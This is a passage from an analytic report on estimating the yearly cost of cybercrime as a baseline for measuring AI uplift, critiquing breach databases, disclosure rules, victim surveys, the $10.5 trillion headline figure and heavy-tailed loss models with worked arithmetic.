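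Verizon's data can't provide a victimisation rate. Nobody knows how many organisations would have appeared in its contributors' files if attacked, so there is nothing to divide the number of breaches by. The caseload grows every year, but new contributors could explain that as easily as new attacks. The data are more useful for filling in the details of a risk model, such as how intruders get in (31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a software flaw) or how often victims pay.

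Even comparisons between industries need care. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), 96% of recorded incidents in healthcare were confirmed breaches, compared with 34% in finance. Hospitals may have to report leaks of patient data but have less reason to report attacks that leak nothing, so these percentages probably don't show how often attackers succeed in each industry. Verizon warns that reporting requirements, outside scrutiny and sample size can all affect how an industry appears.

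### Databases of public incidents

Other databases draw on public information. Advisen, a commercial database used by insurers, gathers cases from sources such as news reports, court documents and official disclosures. The VERIS Community Database, which is free to use, also collects public cases and describes them using Verizon's vocabulary for incidents. The people who enter cases in either database usually had no part in investigating them.

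These databases have severity selection bias, because unusually costly attacks are more likely to become public. A small firm that loses $5,000 and reinstalls its computers doesn't make the news. Lukosiute and colleagues cite the example of a 2018 RAND study, *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk*, which used about 900 Advisen events from 2005 to 2015 that had cost estimates, or roughly 80 a year for the whole world. One of the study's models in effect applied the share of revenue lost in these events to every company in an industry, and produced a total cost of $22.5 trillion.

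Severity selection inflates the mean cost per incident, while under-reporting lowers the apparent victimisation rate. These errors won't necessarily cancel out, because nothing makes them the same size. Severity selection distorts estimates of the very largest attacks less, since those are hard to keep out of the news.

### Ransom payments and leak sites

Cryptocurrency payments are recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger. Chainalysis and similar companies work out which accounts, or wallets, belong to criminals and add up what those wallets receive. This method doesn't depend on victims reporting attacks, because when a company secretly pays a ransom, the payment is still recorded.

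But tracing captures only direct costs, and only those paid in cryptocurrency to wallets that someone has identified. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the total can't be scaled up without knowing what fraction of all criminal payments use cryptocurrency. Much of the money seems to move in other ways, since complaints that mention cryptocurrency accounted for only 54% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Business email compromise typically targets people who make bank transfers, so little of it will appear on a blockchain.

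The total can also include too much. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) cites a Chainalysis estimate that cryptocurrency crime brought in over $51 billion in 2024. That figure covers drug and human trafficking as well as cybercrime, so an analyst would have to remove the trafficking proceeds before using it in a baseline.

Leak sites are websites where ransomware gangs name their victims and publish stolen files to pressure them. Researchers count the names, often within days of an attack, which makes leak sites one of the fastest sources. But the gangs write the entries themselves, so they can exaggerate a theft or repost an old one, and they have little reason to name a victim who pays promptly.

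A change in how victims behave can therefore look like a change in crime. The share of ransomware victims in Verizon's data who refused to pay rose from 64% in the 2025 report to 69% in the 2026 report. If gangs listed every victim who refused and nobody else, this would have made the lists 8% longer with no increase in attacks.

### Disclosure rules

Governments have tried to reduce under-reporting of cyberattacks by making reporting a legal requirement. Three sets of rules matter most in the United States and Europe. The first comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The second is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has to turn into detailed rules. The third is NIS2, an EU directive on the security of essential services.

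| | SEC rule | CIRCIA | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies listed in the US | Operators of critical infrastructure in the US | Mostly medium and large organisations in important sectors in the EU |
| What they report | Incidents that matter to investors ("material" incidents) | Substantial incidents and all ransom payments | Significant incidents |
| Deadline | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for ransom payments | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within a month |
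| Who sees the report | The public | The government | National authorities |
| Timetable | Adopted in 2023, with first disclosures that December | Passed in 2022, with a draft rule in 2024; CISA later moved its target for the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026 | Adopted in 2022; national laws were due by October 2024, and most countries were late |

All three deliberately select for severity, since regulators don't want reports of every minor incident. The SEC rule selects most strongly. A $5 million loss could ruin a small unlisted manufacturer, which doesn't have to file, while a very large company may reasonably decide that the same loss is immaterial. Companies also often disclose an attack before they know what it will cost.

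CIRCIA and NIS2 should be better for counting attacks because they cover many organisations that aren't publicly traded. CIRCIA's reports on ransom payments could be particularly valuable because they would show what share of payments the FBI and blockchain tracers miss. But the reports go to governments, so outside analysts will depend on what the authorities choose to publish. Neither regime will provide much data on fraud against individuals, which makes up most of the FBI's total.

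New reporting requirements also make it harder to compare incident counts over time. Suppose attackers hit 1,000 power companies, hospitals and water utilities every year, and 300 of them report it voluntarily. If a new law raises that to 800, recorded attacks rise by 167% even though the number of actual attacks hasn't changed. If the law takes effect in the same year that a capable new AI model is released, analysts could easily mistake the rise for AI uplift.

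### Changes in categories

A record keeper can create a similar illusion by reorganising its categories. Through 2024, the FBI treated crimes against children as a separate crime type, with 4,472 complaints in that year. In the 2025 report it is a label that can be added to a complaint of another type, such as extortion, and 7,239 complaints carry it. The two counts measure different things, so the 62% difference between them doesn't show how much these crimes rose. The FBI leaves the 2025 entry blank in its own three-year comparison.

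A more important case for modelling attacks is the share of breaches that began with stolen or misused passwords, which fell from 22% in Verizon's 2025 report to 13% in its 2026 report. Security Point Break (2026), a security news site, reports that Verizon attributed some of the fall to its decision to count pretexting separately, so the figures may overstate how much criminals changed their methods. Pretexting means inventing a story to win someone's trust, for example by phoning an employee and pretending to be from the IT department.

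Pretexting accounts for 6% of breaches in Verizon's new data. If all of those cases would previously have counted as password abuse, the new category explains about six points of the nine-point drop in password abuse. An analyst who didn't notice the new category might then adjust a model of phishing or password theft to fit a shift that came mostly from reclassification.

Losses reported to IC3 rose more than a thousandfold, from $17.8 million in 2001 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Far more people now use the internet, keep money online and know that IC3 exists, so the increase is a poor measure of how dangerous criminals have become. Comparing adjacent years under the same definitions avoids most of these problems, although the reporting rate can still change between them.

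### The $10.5 trillion headline

The best-known estimate of the cost of cybercrime is far larger than anything in these records. Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing company, puts the cost at $10.5 trillion in 2025, about 9% of world GDP and 21 times the central estimate of Lukosiute and colleagues.

Braue, writing for the company, lists what the figure includes. Besides stolen money and the cost of repairs, it covers lost productivity, stolen intellectual property, reputational harm and "other factors". The article doesn't say how much each item contributes, how many victims there were or what the average victim lost. Its only visible calculation is a forecast for 2031, which assumes growth of 2.5% a year:

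$10.5 trillion × 1.025⁶ ≈ $12.2 trillion

The $10.5 trillion is itself an old forecast. In 2020 Cybersecurity Ventures predicted that cybercrime would cost $6 trillion in 2021 and grow by 15% a year:

$6 trillion × 1.15⁴ ≈ $10.5 trillion

The figure for 2025 is the same as the one predicted five years earlier, so it was probably not measured afresh. The company has said that its forecast drew on historical figures, recent growth, more hacking by states and gangs, and a growing number of targets, but nobody could reproduce the number from that list. Lukosiute and colleagues likewise found no published method behind the 2024 version, which the security company eSentire released.

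They also warn that security vendors have an incentive to publish large figures because these attract publicity. The sponsor of the 2025 report is a security consultancy whose founder told the company's magazine that calling cybercrime a trillion-dollar problem "wakes people up". This is a good reason to ask for the calculation, though it doesn't show that the number is wrong.

The highest extrapolation from the FBI's 2025 data gives $793 billion in direct losses. For the broader definition to explain the gap between that and $10.5 trillion, all the other costs would have to come to about $9.7 trillion, or 12 times the direct losses. Indirect costs are large in some attacks, and nobody has measured them well, but Cybersecurity Ventures hasn't published any evidence for a ratio that high.

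RAND did publish the methods behind its 2018 study, whose three models gave totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two models estimate how much value would be lost if attacks succeeded, without accounting for how likely the attacks are, so the $10.1 trillion total doesn't independently support the headline figure. The second model also treats every asset as exposed, even a cornfield, as the study acknowledges. Lukosiute and colleagues regard all three totals as theoretical maximums and note that RAND wasn't trying to measure actual yearly losses.

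If the baseline is $10.5 trillion, a 1% uplift would cross a $100 billion threshold, so almost any useful AI model might appear to cross it.

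## What surveys of victims show

Researchers can avoid the reporting problem by asking a random sample of people or companies about cyberattacks in the past year and scaling the answers up to the whole population. A company that kept an attack secret is as likely to be in the sample as one that called the police. Britain's science ministry (DSIT) and interior ministry (the Home Office) survey businesses every year. The newest edition, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), found that only 40% of businesses that had noticed an attack reported their worst one to anyone outside the company.

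Surveys have their own errors, which are worst for rare crimes. If 1% of adults lost money to fraud last year and victims are twice as likely as other people to respond, the survey will put the rate at about 2%. If one adult in 1,000 suffered extortion and one in 1,000 of the others says yes because they misunderstood the question, the measured rate will be about double the true rate. The same mistake would barely affect an estimate of how many people bank online. Respondents also forget incidents or report older ones as if they happened in the past year, and usually nobody checks the losses they report.

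Better monitoring can raise the count too. Some companies told the British interviewers that phishing had increased, but DSIT and the Home Office could not tell whether attackers were sending more emails or software was catching more of them.

### From British companies to the world

Lukosiute and colleagues base their estimate of business losses on the previous edition, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* by DSIT and the Home Office (2025). Interviewers questioned a random sample of 2,180 businesses, mostly by telephone. The sample included very small firms, which rarely appear in databases of public incidents. The survey also reported mean costs, while some other surveys reported only medians or percentages.

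Of these businesses, 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. That can mean no more than a phishing email that fooled nobody, and only 16% of the affected businesses had a harmful outcome such as stolen money or lost files. Those businesses put the cost of their worst incident at £8,260 on average. Spread over all businesses, including those that lost nothing, this comes to:

43% × 16% × £8,260 ≈ £568, or about $726

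The remaining steps turn $726 per business into a world total.

| Step | Factor | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst incident, per business | | $726 | Measured by the survey |
| Add each business's other incidents | 3 | $2,178 | Judgement |
| All UK businesses with employees | 1.43 million | $3.1 billion | Measured by official statistics |
| Add the public sector | 1.8 | $5.6 billion | Judgement, using government spending as a share of GDP |
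| Add the rest of the world | 31 | $174 billion | Judgement, using the ratio of world GDP to UK GDP |

Lukosiute and colleagues round this to $200 billion. They give slightly different values for some inputs in different places, but no combination produces more than about $183 billion, so $175 billion would be a fairer rounding.

The factor of 3 is the least certain input. The interviewers asked only what each business's worst incident had cost, so Lukosiute and colleagues had to guess the cost of the rest. If the rest cost nothing, the factor is 1 and the world total is $58 billion. They calculate that the average affected business faced about 20 attacks in the year, so if every one had cost as much as the worst, the total would be almost $1.2 trillion.

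They think the true factor is closer to the low end, and there are good reasons to agree. More than three-quarters of those 20 attacks come from businesses that reported attacks at least weekly, and most such attacks are phishing emails that fail. Losses are also heavy-tailed, which lowers the factor. A company with three incidents that cost £8,000, £800 and £80 has a factor of only 1.11. A factor of 3 would mean that a typical victim's other incidents together cost twice as much as its worst one, which seems high.

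The factor of 1.8 is probably too high as well. Government spending equals about 44% of British GDP, so Lukosiute and colleagues treat the private sector as the other 56% and divide by that. But this spending includes pensions and benefits, which public bodies pass on to people rather than spend on their own activity. If public bodies made up a fifth of the economy, the factor would be 1.25 and the world total $121 billion. The last step assumes that losses are proportional to GDP, which isn't true even among American states.

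Other problems probably make the estimate too low. Fewer than 80 of the businesses that gave cost data had at least 250 employees. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the average could depend heavily on whether the sample included one of the British companies with more than 100,000 employees. The calculation also assigns no cost to attacks without a harmful outcome, even though staff spend time dealing with them. SC Magazine UK, a trade publication, reports a mean of £1,600 for the worst incident across all affected businesses. Using that figure instead gives £688 per business and a world total of $210 billion.

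On the other hand, the British figures include time when staff couldn't work, which Lukosiute and colleagues define as one of the indirect costs that the estimate leaves out.

### Losses to individuals

For individuals, Lukosiute and colleagues use *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals* (2022) by Breen, Herley and Redmiles, who surveyed about 10,000 American adults in the summer of 2020. The survey described six crimes in plain language and asked victims how much they had lost. Multiplying each crime's victimisation rate by its mean loss gives the expected loss per adult from that crime.

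| Crime | Victims per 10,000 adults | Mean loss | Loss per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or card fraud | 108 | $3,546 | $38.37 |
| Advance-fee fraud (paying for a promised benefit that never comes) | 28 | $1,659 | $4.65 |
| Goods bought but never delivered | 321 | $117 | $3.74 |
| Goods sold but never paid for | 34 | $419 | $1.44 |
| Extortion, including ransomware | 12 | $759 | $0.88 |
| Overpayment scams | 5 | $376 | $0.20 |
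| **All six** | | | **about $49** |

The survey sampled 10,000 people, but its estimate of the loss depends mainly on the answers of about 108 of them, because bank and card fraud accounts for 78% of the loss. The figure for extortion depends on the answers of about a dozen people.

Banks often refund this kind of fraud. Voce and Morgan (2026), in *Cybercrime in Australia 2025*, found that people who lost money to identity crime, mostly through compromised financial accounts, recovered 67% of it on average. A refund often just moves the loss from the customer to the bank, so an analyst who adds the customer's original loss to the bank's will count the same money twice.

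To get from $49 per American adult to a world total, Lukosiute and colleagues adjust for inflation (1.25), divide by the share of cybercrime that the six crimes represent (30%), and multiply by the number of American adults and the ratio of world GDP to US GDP:

$49 × 1.25 ÷ 30% × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

They print the result as $240 billion, although these inputs give $207 billion, and then use $200 billion in their total.

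The 30% share is a bigger problem. It comes from the FBI's complaint data, and Lukosiute and colleagues say it fell from 30% in 2019 to 14% in 2024. They list 14% among their inputs but divide by 30%. Dividing by 14% would give $444 billion.

The right share depends on the year being estimated. Using 30% gives roughly the losses of 2020 in 2024 prices, which has some appeal for a no-AI baseline because the survey predates ChatGPT. Using 14% gives the losses of 2024 if the six crimes stayed the same size while others grew. The 30% is also a share of complaints rather than money, so using it assumes that the missing crimes cost no more per complaint than the six, although they include investment scams, the costliest category in the FBI's data.

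Lukosiute and colleagues also estimate scam revenue from the number of people gangs force to work in scam compounds, mostly in Southeast Asia. They assume 370,000 to 500,000 workers and use reported quotas of $25,000 to $50,000 per worker a month, which gives $111 billion to $300 billion a year. They consider this far too high, because workers may often miss their quotas. The prices gangs charge to release or sell a worker suggest no more than $35 billion. They guess that revenue is between $35 billion and $111 billion.

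That would fit within the $145 billion that the 30% calculation leaves for crimes outside the six. This is weak support, because nobody knows what share of the world's scammers work in these compounds.

### Defence spending and the total

The last component is spending on prevention. Three market research firms put global spending on cybersecurity in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues take about $200 billion as the midpoint and count half of it, because some of the money pays for cleanup after attacks, which the business estimate already includes. The 50% share is an assumption, and they could not check the market figures because the full reports were too expensive. They describe the $200 billion as the revenue of security firms, so it probably leaves out what companies pay their own security staff.

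The three components add up to about $481 billion, or $500 billion after rounding. Lukosiute and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but the outline of the same report gives a range of $200 billion to $550 billion. They don't derive either range from the inputs. The table below shows how changing two of the inputs affects the total.

| Assumption | Businesses | Individuals | Defence | Total |
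|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs as used | $174 billion | $207 billion | $100 billion | $481 billion |
| A business's other incidents cost nothing (factor of 1) | $58 billion | $207 billion | $100 billion | $365 billion |
| The six crimes are 14% of the total | $174 billion | $444 billion | $100 billion | $718 billion |
| Every attack is as costly as the worst (factor of 20) | $1,159 billion | $207 billion | $100 billion | $1,466 billion |

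The narrower range makes sense only as a rough spread of central estimates. It doesn't cover the full uncertainty, since replacing 30% with the 14% in the paper's own table pushes the total far above $550 billion. The 90% interval is the better range to use because it includes that case and excludes only the table's last row, whose assumption no one believes. However, the interval is a judgement and not a statistical margin of error.

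The estimate's lower end of $100 billion looks too low. Half of the smallest market figure for security spending is $77 billion, which would leave $23 billion for the losses of all victims worldwide. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI alone in 2024.

### How one answer can change a national total

In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that surveys of cybercrime losses were too unreliable to trust. In one example, a single person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000. That averages $50 per respondent, which scales up to $10 billion for 200 million adults. If the other 999 people lost nothing, the national estimate comes entirely from one person's unverified answer. If that person typed an extra zero, the estimate should have been $1 billion.

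They argue that because a few victims lose far more than the rest, a random sample may easily include too many of those victims or none. Errors in reported losses also don't cancel out the way they partly do in an opinion poll, where people who say yes by mistake offset some of those who say no by mistake. Nobody can report a loss below zero, so people with small losses can understate them only slightly, and even many such people can't make up for one person who exaggerates by $50,000.

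The British business estimate has the same problem. Only about 7% of the 2,180 businesses sampled, or roughly 150, had a harmful outcome. If one of those had reported a loss of £1 million instead of a few thousand pounds, the mean loss among them would have risen by about £6,700. After scaling, that one telephone interview would have added about $140 billion to the world total. DSIT warns against extrapolating its cost figures, as Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge.

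Herley later co-authored the American survey, which addresses part of his criticism. Its plain wording should reduce misunderstandings, though the answers are still unverified. With 10,000 respondents, a single claim of $50,000 adds $5 per adult, instead of the $50 it would add with 1,000. But $5 is still about a tenth of the $49 per adult behind the world estimate, and adds about $21 billion to it.

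Voce and Morgan's Australian survey is about as large, with 10,593 respondents in 2025 and a fresh sample of similar size a year earlier. They recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join, so the sample wasn't random, and they warn that the results can't be generalised to all Australians. The survey is still useful for seeing how much each kind of measurement changes from year to year.

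The share of respondents who were victims of online fraud rose from 9.7% to 11.1%, after adjustment for differences between the samples. Among victims who had lost or spent money and could say how much, the mean loss fell from A$10,409 to A$3,022. Fraud became 14% more common, but total losses fell by two-thirds if the proportion of victims who lost money stayed the same. The difference in mean losses was not statistically significant, and Voce and Morgan attribute it to a few very large losses in 2024.

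Their figures for online abuse are close to Florêncio and Herley's example. The median cost to victims who lost or spent money was A$300 and the mean was A$4,214. About 324 people gave an amount, and the highest was A$1 million, which the respondent said they had spent dealing with the consequences. If that answer had an average survey weight, it accounted for 73% of the mean, which would have been about A$1,100 without it.

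Voce and Morgan therefore focus on medians, which a single huge answer barely affects. Medians describe the typical victim well, but a baseline needs the mean.

Fraud victims who went to the police or the government's reporting website had a median loss of A$600, compared with A$200 for those who didn't. For identity crime, the medians were A$700 and A$300. Reported losses seem to be larger than unreported ones, so multiplying the FBI's total by 10 to account for unreported crime probably overstates the damage. The size of the overstatement depends on the mean losses, which these figures don't include.

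### The newest British figures

For the 2025/2026 edition, interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. The share that had noticed a breach or attack was again 43%, but the share of those businesses that had a harmful outcome rose from 16% to 19%. Using 19% in the business estimate and keeping everything else the same raises the world total from $174 billion to $206 billion.

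That is an increase of 19%, about the size of the AI uplift that would add $100 billion to the central baseline. But DSIT and the Home Office describe the two percentages as consistent, so the difference could be due to chance. The year before, the share had risen from 13% to 16%, and they found that this change was not statistically significant either. The same calculation with 13% gives $141 billion. Sampling error in this one input could therefore hide a substantial effect of AI on businesses, or create the appearance of one.

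The $206 billion estimate is also only partly updated, because it still uses the old mean cost of £8,260. DSIT and the Home Office no longer publish means because, they say, costs are so skewed and sampling error so high that the mean is not a robust statistic. Publishing it could also expose individual companies when a few of them account for most of the total. The earlier figures support the decision. According to SC Magazine UK, the mean cost of a charity's worst incident rose sevenfold, from £460 in 2024 to £3,240 in 2025.

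Britain's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, found in *Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) that the survey's confidence intervals were too complicated for users to understand fully. It recommended stating the margin of error plainly. It published its review only a month before the survey's new edition, so most of the changes will have to wait until next year.

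The new edition gives percentiles of cost instead of the mean, and it covers all affected businesses, whether or not they had a harmful outcome. The median cost of a business's worst incident was £0. A quarter of businesses reported a cost of £200 or more, and 5% reported £4,000 or more.

These figures give a minimum. If the top 5% lost exactly £4,000 each, the next 20% lost £200 each and everyone else lost nothing, the mean would be £240. Multiplying by 43% gives £103 per business, and the same scaling as before gives a world total of about $32 billion. If the scaling is right, the true total must be higher, but the survey gives no maximum because the costliest incidents could be of any size.

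## Rare, very costly attacks

Surveys are a poor guide to the costliest attacks because so few companies suffer one. Insurers have the same problem with earthquakes and hurricanes. They deal with it by modelling the number of incidents and the cost of each incident separately, so that they can use different evidence for each.

### Modelling number and cost

The usual starting point for the number of incidents is the Poisson distribution. It applies when incidents happen independently and at a constant average rate, λ per year:

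P(k incidents in a year) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

If a type of attack happens once every two years on average (λ = 0.5), 61% of years will have none, 30% will have one and 9% will have two or more.

The distribution used for the cost of each incident must allow for enormous losses. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, so losses vary by multiples rather than fixed amounts. In a Pareto distribution, also called a power law, the chance of exceeding a given loss falls by the same factor every time the loss doubles. Extremely large losses are more likely under a Pareto distribution than under a lognormal one.

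A simulation then combines the two. It draws a number of incidents for one imaginary year, draws a cost for each incident and adds up the costs. After 100,000 imaginary years, the average total is an estimate of expected annual damage, and the share of years above $1 billion is an estimate of the chance that damage exceeds that amount in a given year.

This fits the attackers' formula. The number of actors, attempts per actor and the probability of success multiply to give λ, while damage per success becomes a distribution instead of a single number. AI could raise λ by making attacks more frequent, or change the damage distribution by making the worst attacks worse.

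The assumption that incidents are independent often fails. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of an attack each year. If the attacks are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never get more than 130. But one worm that infected a fifth of the clients would produce 2,000 claims at once. *Cyber Risk* (Lopez, Denuit and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the American actuaries' society CAS, treats this kind of "cyber hurricane" as a separate problem that needs its own stress tests.

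### Why heavy tails make averages unstable

The mean of a lognormal distribution depends on its median and its spread, σ, which is the standard deviation of the logarithms:

Mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Because the spread is squared inside an exponent, a small change in it has a large effect on the mean. The table shows this for a median loss of $100,000. The last row assumes an average of 1,000 incidents a year.

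| | Spread of 1.5 | Spread of 2 | Spread of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | $308,000 | $739,000 | $2.3 million |
| Incidents that cost less than the mean | 77% | 84% | 89% |
| Share of all damage from the costliest 1% of incidents | 20% | 37% | 57% |
| Standard deviation of the yearly total, relative to its mean | 10% | 23% | 72% |

The typical incident is the same in all three columns, but expected damage is more than seven times higher in the last column than in the first. An analyst would struggle to tell which column is right. If the true spread is 2 and the analyst has 30 recorded losses, a 95% margin of error runs from about 1.5 to 2.5, which covers every spread in the table.

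The last row matters most for uplift because, even with 1,000 incidents a year and no change in the underlying risk, the yearly total would often move by 20% or more by chance. A 20% rise after the release of a new model would therefore be weak evidence that AI had caused it. AI could also raise expected damage without changing the typical loss. If it increased the spread from 2 to 2.2, the median loss would stay at $100,000 while the mean loss rose by 52%.

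### Are data breaches growing?

Researchers have tested these distributions mostly on data breaches, because a count of stolen records is easier to find than a loss in dollars. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analysed 956 events between 2000 and November 2008, mostly in the United States. They measured each by the number of people whose personal information was lost. Above about 70,000 people, the sizes followed a power law:

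P(size ≥ V) = (70,000 ÷ V)^0.7

With this exponent, breaches ten times as large are only five times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size accounts for twice as many stolen identities as the step below it. The sum grows without limit as larger breaches are included. Mathematically, any exponent of 1 or less gives an infinite mean.

The size of a breach is limited by the number of people whose data thieves can steal, but the mean then depends largely on that limit. If no breach could affect more than 100 million people, the formula would give a mean of about 1.9 million people for breaches above the threshold. With a limit of one billion, the mean would be about 4 million.

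The number of events grew explosively until July 2006 and then levelled off, while the distribution of sizes stayed much the same. Maillart and Sornette point out that the total number of stolen identities would grow faster and faster even at a constant rate of events, because a longer record is more likely to include a gigantic breach. By their formula, doubling the length of the record multiplies the total by about 2.7.

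Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, used a later list of 4,571 publicised American breaches from 2005 to September 2015, 2,253 of which included the number of records exposed. They tried more than 20 distributions for breach size, and the lognormal was the only one their test did not reject. Their models showed no growth in either the size or frequency of breaches over the decade. Average breach size seemed to rise after 2013 when they plotted it by year, but the trend was much less obvious by month or quarter.

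The two studies disagree less about growth than they seem to. The surge in the older data ended in 2006, a year after the newer data begins. American states were also passing laws at the time that required companies to disclose breaches, so some of the surge may have been better reporting. Both studies also explain how heavy tails can make a stable risk look as if it is getting worse. If the risk stays constant for ten years, the largest breach has a 10% chance of falling in the final year. A record-breaking attack soon after a new AI model appears is therefore not, by itself, good evidence of uplift.

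Their disagreement about the tail is more important. Edwards and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, to breaches of every size, and they acknowledge that the largest breaches deviate from it. Maillart and Sornette fitted only the large breaches and found a power law with no finite mean. For estimating catastrophes, how well a curve fits the largest breaches matters more than how well it fits overall.

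Later events suggest that the lognormal model was too optimistic. Edwards and colleagues estimated a 25.7% chance of another breach of 80 million records within three years. Yahoo disclosed a theft from at least 500 million accounts in September 2016, and a year later the credit agency Equifax disclosed a breach affecting more than 140 million people. Two such breaches would be less surprising if the distribution had a heavier tail, though they don't refute the model.

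Edwards and colleagues also found that the Poisson distribution fitted the daily number of breaches very badly, because breaches clustered more than independent events at a constant rate would. They suggest that rates differ between attackers and between organisations, or that companies choose to announce bad news on Fridays and before holidays. A Poisson model would therefore underestimate how often many breaches fall on the same day.

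### Losses in money

Counting records does not settle how much breaches cost. Edwards and colleagues applied two published cost models to their forecast and estimated the cost of breaches over three years at $4 billion with one and $179 billion with the other.

Sasha Romanosky's 2016 study of about 12,000 incidents in the Advisen database used actual losses where they were available. The median data breach cost about $170,000, but the mean was almost $6 million, around 35 times as much. If the losses were lognormal, that ratio would imply a spread of about 2.7, beyond the last column of the table above. Romanosky concluded that the typical incident cost a company only about 0.4% of its annual revenue. That may explain why many companies spend little on security, but it is little help in estimating total losses, which depend on the mean.

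In 2019, Martin Eling and Jan Wirfs extracted cyber losses from a database of companies' operational losses and modelled ordinary and extreme losses separately. They fitted one distribution to losses below a chosen threshold and a Pareto-type distribution to losses above it. The Pareto-type distribution comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. Modelling the two groups separately keeps thousands of small incidents from determining the estimated distribution of extreme losses. But few incidents exceed the threshold, so that estimate is imprecise.

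The most recent figures are much higher. According to *Estimating Cyber Loss Magnitude*, by the security company mnemonic, a 2025 study by the Cyentia Institute, an American research firm, puts the median direct loss for 2024 at about $2.9 million, 17 times Romanosky's median for data breaches. Mnemonic also indicates that the 2024 figure is higher than the median for 2015 to 2024 as a whole, which suggests that typical losses have grown.

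An analyst would have to rule out a change in which incidents get recorded before treating this as growth in the underlying risk. The median depends heavily on how costly an incident must be to get recorded. The British survey included many harmless phishing emails, so its median was £0.

Insurers check losses before paying, but their payouts don't consistently measure what an attack cost. Lopez and colleagues explain that payouts for the same attack can differ because policies offer different options, including whether to cover ransoms. Insurers have also disputed whether policies cover attacks by states. After NotPetya, some tried unsuccessfully to refuse claims by citing the exclusion for acts of war. Claims data also exclude companies without insurance.

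Reliable public data are scarce, so Lopez and colleagues built a database of simulated claims using expert judgement and market figures. Actuaries can use it to compare models and see how they respond to different assumptions. It cannot provide independent evidence about the tail, because its creators chose the tail's shape.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two worms in 2017 provide the best evidence of how much a single attack can cost. WannaCry encrypted files and demanded ransoms. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine, destroyed data and spread around the world. It hit tens of thousands of companies and cost some of them hundreds of millions of dollars, according to FDD's *The Economic Costs of Cyber Risk* (2021).

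Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. However, Lukosiute and colleagues mention a high-end estimate of $10 billion for WannaCry. The two WannaCry figures are compatible if $1 billion is a central estimate and $10 billion an upper limit, but a tenfold uncertainty is very large for one of the most famous cyberattacks.

Estimates differ partly because most victims never publish their losses, so analysts have to extrapolate from the few that do. Analysts also differ in how much indirect damage they count. When a worm stops a shipping company's computers, factories waiting for parts lose production too. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva traced NotPetya through supply chains and found that the effect on customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Firms later recover some of these losses, for instance when a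 factory catches up on delayed orders, so analysts have to decide how much to subtract.

The choice of figure has little effect on the yearly baseline. Halstead and Righetti's chart of major worm attacks covers 1998 to 2023. Spread over those 26 years, NotPetya's $10 billion comes to $385 million a year, less than 0.1% of the $500 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for all cybercrime.

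Counting one more attack can greatly change the baseline for single catastrophic attacks. If NotPetya was the only worm to cost $10 billion in the 26-year record, the historical rate is 3.8% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 21%. If WannaCry also cost $10 billion, the rate doubles to 7.7%. If AI raised the true rate from 4% to 12% a year, detecting the increase would take decades of data.

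These intervals also wrongly assume that the two attacks were independent. Both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Both happened within three months of the leak. An analyst could reasonably count them as one event, a leak that led to two worms, and ask how often such leaks happen.

The recorded damage also depended on luck. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch, which stopped it after seven hours. NotPetya's creators designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it spread far beyond. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of these attacks, with modest changes to the code, could have caused about $100 billion in damage. If one in ten attacks like NotPetya turned out that way and the rest cost $10 billion, the average would be $19 billion. A baseline that used only the recorded damage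 would miss almost half of that.

### What a record without attacks allows

For even larger attacks there may be no events to count. A clean record still limits how high the rate can be. If attacks follow a Poisson distribution with rate λ, the chance of seeing none in 20 years is e^(−20λ). Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

e^(−20λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ 20 = 15% a year

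Twenty years without an attack is compatible with a rate of up to about 15% a year, or roughly one attack every seven years. This upper limit is about three divided by the number of years without an attack, so it is 30% a year after ten years and 3% after a century. Showing that the rate is below 1% a year with this method would require 300 years without an attack.

The 15% is only an upper limit, and a rate of zero fits the record even better. To get a single best estimate, a Bayesian analyst has to add a starting assumption about how plausible each rate is. Treating every rate as equally plausible gives an estimate of 5% a year after 20 years without an attack. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, gives 2.5% from the same record. For an attack that would cause $100 billion in damage, the expected loss is $5 billion a year under the first assumption and $2.5 billion under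 the second, compared with $15 billion at the upper limit.

The rule also requires the rate to have stayed constant. Twenty peaceful years provide little evidence about the risk in a year when two major powers are at war.

### A blackout larger than any on record

The American power grid is one example. GAO's *Preparing for Evolving Cybersecurity Threats Facing the U.S. Electric Grid* (2019) noted that cyberattacks had reportedly never caused a power outage in the United States, although they had disrupted grids abroad. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported that the country had still avoided a large-scale grid breach as of March 2026.

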